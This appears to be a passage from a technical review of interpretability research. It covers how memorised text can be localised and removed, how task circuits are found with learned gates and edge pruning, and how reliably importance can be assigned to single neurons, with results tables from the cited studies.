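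Both methods harmed performance on ordinary text more when removing the natural stories than when removing the random strings. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but was much less effective on the stories. Tests that plant unusual text, including TinyMem's noise and backdoors, may therefore make deletion look easier than it is for the poems and licences that real models reproduce.

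Ghosal and colleagues also prove that training favours shared storage in a simplified network with two linear layers. Gradient descent in this network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If a passage activates four directions equally, storing a change of size 1 in one direction gives a sum of 1, while sharing it equally among all four gives 4 × (¼)² = ¼. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, so it offers a possible explanation for the experiments but doesn't show that large language models must behave this way.

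Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by ablating weights, with little harm to the model's performance on other text. This seems to conflict with the result from Ghosal and colleagues, but Eichin and colleagues measured exact recitation, while Ghosal and colleagues measured the rise in loss. A small edit could stop a model from reciting a passage and leave most of its knowledge of the passage intact.

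How cleanly a memorised passage can be removed may also depend on how often it appeared in training. Eichin and colleagues compared memorised passages that occurred more than five times with rarer ones. For the frequent passages, training on other text tended to undo the memory, so the model needed repetition to keep it. For the rare ones, the updates from other text were on average almost unrelated to the memory. This suggests rare passages may share less with ordinary language and be easier to remove cleanly. The stories that Ghosal and colleagues repeated 128 times would be among the harder cases.

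Collateral damage can occur even when a method picks exactly the neurons that a text trained. Ghosal and colleagues tried to decide in advance where memorised text would be stored, by letting repeated stories change only a reserved group of neurons and all other text change only the rest. This made the model worse at ordinary text. Removing the reserved neurons made it worse still, and the harm from removal grew as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to the reserved ones.

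Their proposed alternative, memorisation sinks, shares 70% of the feed-forward neurons among all texts and keeps the other 30% as a pool, from which each text activates its own fixed selection. Any given pool neuron is usually off, so the shared neurons learn not to depend on it, and other texts overwrite its contents less often. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

On the children's stories, the model without its pool predicted new text about as well as a normally trained one. Removing the pool raised its loss on the repeated stories to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still stored part of the memorised text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method requires identifying repeated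 copies of a text during training, but it still worked with errors in about 10% of cases.

Sinks can't help with a model that has already been trained, but they could test importance scores better than Chang and colleagues' injection test does. Unlike the neurons in that test, each text's own pool neurons learn the text during pretraining, while the model learns everything else. A researcher could leave the pool neurons switched on, run HARD CONCRETE on one repeated story, and check whether it ranks that story's own neurons above the shared ones.

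## Which heads, neurons and connections a task needs

Researchers can train gates on many examples of a task, such as choosing the right pronoun, as well as on one memorised passage. The units whose gates stay open form a **circuit**, a small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour on the task when researchers remove or overwrite the rest. A circuit may be small enough for a person to work out how the model does the task.

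### Early work on heads and subnetworks

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, took a trained English-to-Russian translation model and put a hard-concrete gate on each of the 48 attention heads in its encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence. They then trained the encoder's weights and the gates together under an L0 penalty. Removing 38 heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15 from about 29.6. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25.

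Before pruning, Voita and colleagues sorted the heads by what they attend to. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link words such as a verb and its subject more accurately than a guess based on their usual distance apart. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, at least one head still performed each role when only 17 heads were left. With fewer heads, some positional heads began to track syntax too. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that roles couldn't move there, but roles could still move between encoder heads. The remaining heads are therefore better evidence of which roles translation needs than of which heads originally performed them.

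Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining, scoring each head from gradients as Taylor pruning does. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT before performance noticeably fell, far less than the 79% that Voita and colleagues removed from their encoder. The models differ, but retraining probably explains part of the difference.

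Ranking heads by this gradient score worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one, possibly because the measured effects were too small to rank. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight changed BLEU significantly when removed alone, and removing four of those improved it. The effects of removing single heads correlated across two test sets (coefficient above 0.5), so many of the important heads may be useful for text in general. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) uses the same score to look for specialised heads, but removes each task's most important heads instead of the least important.

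Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used gates to test what BERT had learned about grammar. The usual method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vectors, but the probe may itself learn the task. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights, trained hard-concrete gates on them, and added only a simple output layer for each task. They repeated the search on a BERT whose encoder weights they had reset to random values. In dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, the gated network scored 86.9 with the trained encoder and 54.3 with the random one. An ordinary probe scored 76.7 and 54.1.

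In part-of-speech tagging, the difference was much smaller (93.4 and 87.5). The random encoder still had BERT's trained word embeddings, which often indicate a word's part of speech, so a high score is weak evidence about the encoder. The locations of the surviving weights are more informative. In the trained encoder, the weights for part-of-speech tagging were in the lowest layers, followed by those for parsing and then those for recognising names. In the random encoder, they were spread evenly. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method, with a threshold to turn the gates into a binary mask.

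### Matching the full model

Searches for circuits usually keep the weights frozen and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. A typical objective is

KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

The KL divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, while the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. This circuit would still be perfectly accurate on a test that only checks whether it gives the right name the higher probability.

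Like HARD CONCRETE, this objective favours a small sufficient set, so it can leave out backup units. It can also keep units that make the answer worse, because it rewards matching the full model. If one head lowers the probability of the right name, a circuit without that head will be more accurate than the full model but will match its output less closely. Rewarding correct answers instead would favour closing that head's gate.

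### What replaces a closed unit

Many circuit searches don't set a closed unit to zero. With a gate z, they replace the unit's activation with

z × (activation on the prompt) + (1 − z) × (replacement value)

The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on a **corrupted prompt**, a similar prompt with a different right answer. For "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", a corrupted prompt might replace Evan with Anna.

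Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 on all text. Neuron B has an activation of 5 on prompts of this form but averages 1 on ordinary text. Neuron C has an activation of 1 after a male name and −1 after a female name, and averages 0. Closing their gates on the Evan prompt changes their activations by these amounts.

| Neuron | Zero | Mean over ordinary text | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
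| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With zero ablation, the search may need all three neurons. With corrupted activations, it needs only C, even if B is what makes the model expect a pronoun. The corrupted prompt also determines what the circuit has to distinguish. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about Mary and John in which the model must name the person who receives something. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to make the right name more likely than the random one, rather than produce a name from scratch.

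In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue for using corrupted activations because zero and mean ablation may lead the search to build a new solution instead of finding the model's own. Masks can create new abilities. Arun Mallya and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, adapted a trained image classifier to new tasks by learning which weights to mask. Corrupted activations reduce this risk because each unit really takes those values on similar text. But they don't remove it, since mixing activations from two prompts can put the network in a state that neither prompt would produce.

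### Gating connections

A head's output may matter to one later layer and be irrelevant to another. A gate on the head can't separate the two uses, so Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put gates on the connections between units instead. Each unit reads the sum of earlier outputs, and the connection from unit j to unit i is the term that j adds to the sum i reads. With gates, the input to unit i becomes

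Σⱼ (zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ)

where yⱼ is unit j's output on the prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Every unit now reads a different sum, so the method has to store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes a lot of memory. The units are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, not neurons. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each unit its own gate, because with connection gates alone the search had trouble closing enough of them.

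"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with two earlier methods on GPT-2 small. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each circuit, the set of connections a method kept, contained about 3.4% of the model's connections.

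| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | **0.25** | 46 minutes | **0.20** | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing. These examples came from 30 sentence templates. With only one template, and on a pronoun task, both methods did almost as well as Edge Pruning unless the circuits were very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that estimating each connection separately is good enough for simple tasks.

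Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. This check is useful but easy, because such networks contain little besides the program. The method also scales to CodeLlama-13B, where it found a circuit for evaluating logical expressions that uses 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections. This took 32 high-end graphics cards.

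### Gating blocks, heads and neurons together

Haider and colleagues gate the units of GPT-2 small rather than the connections between them. They use 55,465 hard-concrete gates for whole blocks, attention heads, components inside the attention blocks, feed-forward neurons and components of the feed-forward output. Closing a block's gate also closes everything inside the block. Gating every connection between neurons would be impractical even in a model this small, because its 36,864 feed-forward neurons form over 600 million pairs in different layers.

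Their objective combines the KL divergence, the L0 penalty and a term that pushes the right answer's score above the wrong answer's by a set margin. Because of the last term, the search rewards favoring the right answer as well as matching the original model. After training, a gate counts as open if its randomly sampled value has a more than 50% chance of being above zero.

The method was tested on tasks involving indirect objects and pronouns, and on a "greater than" task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1743 and should choose a later year. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer or range of answers above the wrong one.

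| Task and method | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Connections removed | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, EAP | 19.4% | 0% | **96.7%** | 2.447 | 0% |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | **0.169** | 95.2% |
| Indirect object, Haider and colleagues | **76.4%** | **73.6%** | 93.7% | 0.466 | **95.8%** |
| Pronouns, EAP | 26.4% | 0% | 93.7% | 0.148 | 90.3% |
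| Pronouns, Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | **98.9%** | **0.070** | **98.8%** |
| Pronouns, Haider and colleagues | **77.8%** | **91.1%** | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater than, EAP | 21.5% | 0% | 96.0% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| Greater than, Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | **0.044** | 97.0% |
| Greater than, Haider and colleagues | **93.8%** | **90.9%** | **99.2%** | 0.048 | **99.2%** |

Haider and colleagues conclude that their circuits are much more compact than those found by the other two methods. Their circuits do have fewer neurons, but the other methods have no gates on neurons and could remove them only by cutting off a whole feed-forward block. Edge Pruning removed more connections on two of the three tasks and matched the full model more closely on all three. The comparison of connections puts Haider and colleagues at a disadvantage, because they assumed that every remaining unit was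 connected to every other. When they pruned connections as a second step, they removed 97.1% of those in their circuit for indirect objects.

DiscoGP, which gates connections and single weights, had an accuracy of 93.1% on the indirect object task but a KL divergence of 6.7. Its circuit nearly always preferred the right name to the wrong one, but its predictions over the whole vocabulary differed greatly from the full model's. DiscoGP uses zero ablation, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods, but they show that accuracy on two options can be high even when a circuit reproduces the model's predictions poorly.

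The circuits are small compared with the model but large in absolute terms. The circuit for indirect objects keeps 34 heads and 9,735 feed-forward neurons, far too many for a person to inspect. The circuit for "greater than" keeps nine heads and 3,366 neurons.

Haider and colleagues then applied the method to two Llama models. The percentages in the table are the shares removed.

| Model and task | Heads kept | Feed-forward neurons kept |
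|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, indirect object | 58 of 512 (88.7%) | 23,193 of 131,072 (82.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 92 of 1,024 (91.0%) | 93,803 of 458,752 (79.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pronouns | 32 of 512 (93.8%) | 25,320 of 131,072 (80.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pronouns | 56 of 1,024 (94.5%) | 87,728 of 458,752 (80.9%) |

They report that these circuits closely match the full models. For GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the circuit for indirect objects has a KL divergence of 0.56 and an accuracy of 97.5%, and the circuit for pronouns has a KL divergence of 0.23 and an accuracy of 98.0%. The indirect-object circuit matches GPT-2 XL no better than its counterpart matches GPT-2 small.

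Haider and colleagues infer from the Llama results that larger models contain more redundancy and don't need denser circuits. The share of neurons removed is similar in both models, but the number kept is about four times as large in the 8B model. If choosing between two names required a fixed mechanism, that number should have stayed about the same. The larger model may spread the work over more neurons, or the search may leave open many gates that contribute almost nothing. They also describe pronouns as consistently easier to compress than indirect objects. That is true of heads in both models, but in the 1B model the pronoun circuit keeps slightly more neurons than the indirect-object circuit.

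One result for GPT-2 XL suggests that the search doesn't always prune fully at the finer levels. For "greater than", it closed the attention blocks in 44 of the 48 layers and kept all 25 heads in each of the other four. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation is highly localised. But it would be odd for a task to need every head in four layers and none elsewhere. The block gates may have done all the pruning, leaving too little pressure to close the gates on individual heads. Running the search again with gates on only those 100 heads would show whether the task needs them all.

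On Llama 3.2 1B, the search for the indirect-object circuit kept the same heads with five random seeds, mostly in layers 8–11 and 14–15. The share of units kept in each layer also varied little between seeds. Many of the surviving heads in the last two layers attend to the right name and raise its score, as in the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced by hand in GPT-2. These results are good evidence for the heads but weaker evidence for the neurons, because the search could keep a similar number of neurons in each layer without keeping the same ones.

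### Learned masks and gradient attribution

Training gates takes much longer than computing gradients once, so it matters whether it finds better circuits. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

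MIB measures how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer to the corrupted prompt's answer, as a difference m between their scores before the model turns these into probabilities. Faithfulness is then

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 when every unit's activation is replaced with its corrupted one. A circuit with m = 2 then has a faithfulness f of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit with m = 6, perhaps because it omits a head that makes the right answer less likely, has a faithfulness of 1.25. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarise the results with two measures. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is larger when circuits do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller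 when circuits behave like the model. A faithfulness of 1.25 adds more to the first measure than 0.75 does, but both add the same amount to the second.

They found that attribution methods and learned masks both do better than the other approaches. Gradient attribution did poorly in the Edge Pruning experiments, but those results came mainly from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with many templates and few connections kept. In tests by Haider and colleagues, EAP also failed on the indirect-object task but had a KL divergence of only 0.09 on the "greater than" task. Gradients may work well on many tasks and fail badly where units interact strongly. A single attribution run also ranks every unit, so it gives circuits of all ten sizes, whereas a mask trained for one size may be poor at another.

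The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. A researcher who runs one search once may therefore include units that another run or method would reject. MIB's circuits usually consist of heads and whole blocks, so its results don't settle which approach is better for neurons.

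### Models trained to have small circuits

Pruning may find large circuits because nothing in ordinary training keeps a task's mechanism compact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each step, which is magnitude pruning repeated throughout training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

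Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find each circuit, they put binary gates on neurons, on components inside the attention heads, and on the points where each block reads from or writes to the vector passed between layers. A closed gate replaces the activation with its mean over the training data. They trained the gates with a method similar to the straight-through estimator. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

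Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on general code. Size here mainly means the number of non-zero weights connecting the surviving units. A dense model has a non-zero weight between almost every pair of units that can be connected, so some of this difference would remain even if both circuits had the same number of units. Comparing unit counts would show how much the mechanism itself shrinks.

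The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine weights, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so nearly all their other uses could be checked.

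Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each of the three circuits they interpreted, partly to remove units with almost no effect that the pruning had kept. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

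Training a sparse model does not identify the important neurons in an existing dense model. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations.

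### Other circuits and other prompts

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the task under the chosen replacement values, but another circuit may do just as well, as with neurons A and B in the Dublin example. Finding the same circuit with different random seeds is only limited evidence that there is no alternative, because the same penalty and starting values could lead every run to A. A better test would be to close the first circuit's gates permanently and search again. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit with perfect fidelity can misrepresent the full model's computation.

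Gao and colleagues also removed the circuit's units and left the rest of the network intact. Performance dropped severely, so the rest of the network probably doesn't contain a complete backup, though another circuit could use some of the same units.

Nearly all these tests use prompts of the same form as those in the search. Haider and colleagues trained their gates for indirect objects on 200 sentences and tested them on 1,000 others built from the same templates. A head could behave differently on prompts of another form. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a study that learned gates over heads and found that a head's effect can depend on the context.

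To measure the effect of changing only the form of the prompt, Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits for the same logical expressions task in CodeLlama-13B, one using prompts with an instruction and the other using prompts with three solved examples. They then tested each circuit on both kinds of prompt and measured agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

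| Circuit | Connections | Instruction, accuracy / agreement | Examples, accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% / 100% | 89.3% / 100% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% / 90.0% | 74.5% / 79.0% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% / 84.5% | 87.3% / 91.3% |
| Connections in both | 653 | 72.5% / 79.8% | 68.3% / 72.5% |

The circuits share far more connections than expected by chance, and Bhaskar and colleagues reasonably infer that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But the circuit found with the instruction is 2.8 points less accurate than the full model on prompts with the instruction and 14.8 points less accurate on the other kind. It also gives a different answer from the full model on one in ten of the instruction prompts, which is more often than you would expect from the small gap in accuracy.

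A circuit is more convincing if it predicts behaviour on prompts the search never used. In one of the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding tokens, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. They predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and lead the model to write too few closing brackets. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests they may also rely on an average, although confirming this would require examining their circuits.

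## Whether importance can be assigned to single neurons

A ranking of neurons is useful only if each neuron's importance is roughly the same when measured on a different sample of text. Mishra tested this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that researchers can measure importance for groups of about 100 neurons but not for single ones.

### Effects below the measurement floor

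Mishra removed neurons individually or in groups and measured the change in the loss on the model's written reasoning. The median change from removing one neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding error alone could produce. Mishra also scored neurons on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

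| Neurons removed together | Correlation between halves | Correlation expected from rounding error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. Suppose each neuron has a true effect that is the same in both halves, with a typical size s of 0.000024. If the effects of different neurons are independent and add up, a group of G neurons has a typical effect of √G × s. With an error e of 0.0001 in each measurement, the expected correlation is

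Gs²/(Gs² + e²)

This is crude, but it gives a similar rise from almost no agreement to good agreement, even though every neuron's importance in it is stable. The low correlations may therefore come from imprecise measurement rather than unstable importance. The negative value for groups of three is probably due to chance, which suggests the other values are uncertain too.

Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Yavuz found this format too coarse for measuring single-neuron effects and repeated his capital-city experiment in float32, which keeps about seven. The effects of his 12 selected neurons were then almost additive, with the sum of the single effects explaining 99% of the variation across all 4,096 subsets. These neurons had strong effects and came from a smaller model, so the effects of typical neurons might still be unmeasurable. Repeating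 Mishra's experiment in float32 would show how much of the instability remains.

A median also describes a typical neuron, but localisation depends on the exceptional ones. Suppose ten neurons out of 1,000 have large, stable effects and the other 990 have none. Both halves of the data would rank the same ten highest, yet the correlation over all 1,000 would be only about 0.03. The overlap between the top-ranked neurons in each half would be a better test.

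Mishra's own results suggest that the top of the ranking carries information. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of neurons raised the loss on reasoning by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085, a difference that a ranking made entirely of noise couldn't produce.

### Cancellation

Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons individually. In 90% of the groups, removing the whole group raised the loss, even though the individual effects added up to a decrease. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons.

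For example, four neurons could each add 1 to a total whose ideal value is 2.1, with the loss equal to half the squared difference between the two.

| Neurons removed | Total | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.805 | |
| 1 | 3 | 0.405 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.005 | −1.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.605 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.205 | +0.40 |

Each neuron looks harmful by itself, because the total is too high and removing any one neuron brings it closer to the ideal. The four separate effects on the loss sum to −5.60, but removing all four neurons raises the loss by 0.40. More precise measurement wouldn't help, because the single effects are already exact and their sum still has the wrong sign for the group's effect.

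A small error shared by all the measurements could also explain Mishra's figures. The summed effects were negative in all 50 groups and typically about ten times as large as the group effects. Independent rounding errors would have made about half of the sums positive. But if every single-neuron effect came out too low by 0.00002, a fifth of the measurement floor, the sum over 100 neurons would be too low by 0.002, while the group's own effect would contain the error only once.

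It is also unclear how Mishra measured the effects of single neurons. Mishra describes ablation in the main text but, in the limitations section, names the method as attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. When Mishra checked these estimates against real ablations, the rank correlation was 0.65, too low to pass the study's own test. A sum of gradient estimates ignores all interactions between neurons, so it could have the wrong sign even where the true effects of single neurons had the right one.

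Interactions were much weaker among the neurons Yavuz selected for his two-step questions, such as the one about the Lion King. In three models, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of the two neurons' separate effects. But he chose most of these neurons for their strong individual effects, which favours neurons that work alone.

### Neurons that can replace each other

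Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups instead of single neurons. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by activation times gradient on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that repeatedly scored high together. One group has six neurons in six layers and, after the word "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel.

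To see how the six neurons work together, they switched off almost all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts. The table shows the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one partner | 0.65 |
| The strongest and the same partner | 0.07 |
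| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neither removing neurons one at a time nor searching for the smallest sufficient set would describe this group of six well. The first method would give all six a score near zero, including the one that can produce most of the group's effect by itself. The second would probably keep two of them and drop the other four.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Removing all four of a small Llama model's critical neurons raised perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude, while removing any smaller subset did only mild damage. Other behaviours, however, depend on one neuron. Shilov and colleagues found that removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

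Mishra's threshold of 100 neurons is therefore not a general minimum. Six neurons with the same function can have a large, repeatable effect, even if a hundred neurons with unrelated functions have a barely measurable one. It is less certain how common such small groups are. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

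Chang and colleagues' recovery of injected neurons is a weaker answer to Mishra. It shows that an importance score can pick out single neurons with large effects, but Chang and colleagues created those large effects by storing a whole sentence in only a few hundred neurons. A passage learned in pretraining may depend on many more neurons, each with an effect too small to measure.

Their gate methods avoid one of Mishra's problems, since training a gate doesn't require subtracting two almost equal losses. The random gates of HARD CONCRETE can also detect neurons that replace each other. But a second search might still produce a different ranking.

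### Agreement between examples, samples and seeds

The neurons that matter can change from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani scored the units of five models on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and kept the top 10% for each example. They measured what share of each example's top units were also in the top 10% for at least half of all the examples. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons.

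The few neurons that did recur were important, and removing them hurt their own task far more than removing another task's neurons did. For heads and blocks, removing another task's units did about as much damage as removing the task's own, so these larger units recur mainly because every task uses them.

The selected components depended heavily on the scoring method. Of the neurons selected by at least one of two gradient-based methods on the same task, only 16% were selected by both. For heads and blocks, the figure was 23%. One of these methods, applied to two different tasks, selected sets of heads and blocks that overlapped by 56%.

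Repeating a search with another random seed also changes which neurons it selects more than which heads it selects. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran searches with five seeds in two models of protein sequences. The table shows how many of the units selected in any search were selected in at least four.

| Model | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 180 (83%) | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) |
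| ESM-C | 102 of 124 (82%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

This is far more overlap than chance would give, but most of the neurons that one search selects could be missing from the next. *Induction Meets Biology* keeps only the units found in at least four searches, a sensible precaution that other studies could adopt.

Learned masks can be more stable. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), five seeds gave exactly the same mask for a simple text-editing task. The method trains its gates without random noise, so the seeds changed only details such as the order of the training data. HARD CONCRETE draws new random gates at every step, so it might be less consistent. Running it several times on one passage and comparing the top 0.5% of neurons would be an easy way to test this.

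Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out other circuits either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits that both identify indirect objects with perfect accuracy and share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits also change when the prompts are rephrased or a new sample is drawn from the same source. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the sample of prompts along with other choices, such as the ablation method and the size of the circuit, for one model and one task. The circuits scored 0.27 for instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. They were therefore more stable than chance, but much of each circuit still depended on the researcher's choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends treating a circuit as a statistical estimate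 and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

### The tokens that a score covers

Mishra's results for attention heads show how much a ranking depends on the text used for scoring. Pruning heads by the loss on the final answer made two models about 30 percentage points less accurate than pruning them by the loss on the reasoning. The loss on the final answer is close to zero because the answer already appears in the reasoning.

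Removing the reasoning from the prompt raised the loss on the answer by 1.2 to 1.7, so the model no longer had an almost certain answer to copy. Heads scored on this harder version still did just as badly, 27.6 and 35.9 points below heads scored on the reasoning. So a loss near zero can't be the whole problem. The scored tokens also have to include the behaviour the researcher cares about.

The measure of damage matters too. In one model with seven billion parameters, pruning by the answer loss gave accuracy about 20 points lower than pruning by the reasoning loss, although the difference was too noisy to be conclusive. The less accurate model nevertheless had a lower loss on the reasoning, so it would have looked better in a study that reported only perplexity.

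Mishra then tried to separate neurons used for reasoning from generally useful ones by subtracting each neuron's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning text. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this difference raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance. Mishra concludes that the two kinds of importance can't be separated.

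This test can't establish that for neurons. Suppose removing neuron X raises the loss by 0.5 on both reasoning and other text, while removing neuron Y raises it by 0.3 on reasoning only. X ranks higher by plain importance, and Y ranks higher by the difference between the two increases. Removing X damages reasoning more, even though Y is the neuron specific to reasoning. The test would also have to compare the damage to other text.

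The evidence on heads is stronger. For heads, the ranking by difference differed from the ranking by plain importance no more than the difference rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. This is consistent with Li and Subramani, who found that neurons were specific to a task but large units were not.

### Neurons for mathematics and code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for task-specific neurons in four Qwen models trained for mathematics or code. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

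(average activation on the task − average activation on other text) / standard deviation

The other text consisted of dialogue and questions about passages. Removing the least selective neurons hurt performance on the task less than removing random ones at every level from 5% to 35%, though Siam and colleagues used only two random selections. Removing the most selective 10% reduced accuracy on the task to almost zero but left answers on the other text fairly similar to the original model's. Removing the least selective neurons changed those answers more than removing the most selective ones did.

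These opposite patterns are good evidence that the two groups of neurons have different functions. They are weak evidence about single neurons, because 10% of the neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters is about 25,000, and a few hundred of these might be responsible for the collapse.

A low selectivity score also doesn't mean that a neuron is unimportant. Removing the least selective 5% of neurons cut the smaller code model's score on a programming test from 62.8% to 47.6%. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron can be very active on the task and still have a low selectivity score because it is even more active elsewhere. They also measured activations only while the model read its prompts, so the selectivity score could miss neurons that matter when the model works out the solution.

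### Hallucination neurons

Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving plausible but false answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when this will happen. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They trained a classifier to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones using each neuron's contribution to its layer. An L1 penalty removed most neurons from the classifier, and they selected the rest.

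The classifier needed only four to nine neurons for each of three sets of questions. It would score a hallucinated answer above a correct one 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and 63% on web searches, compared with 50% for guessing.

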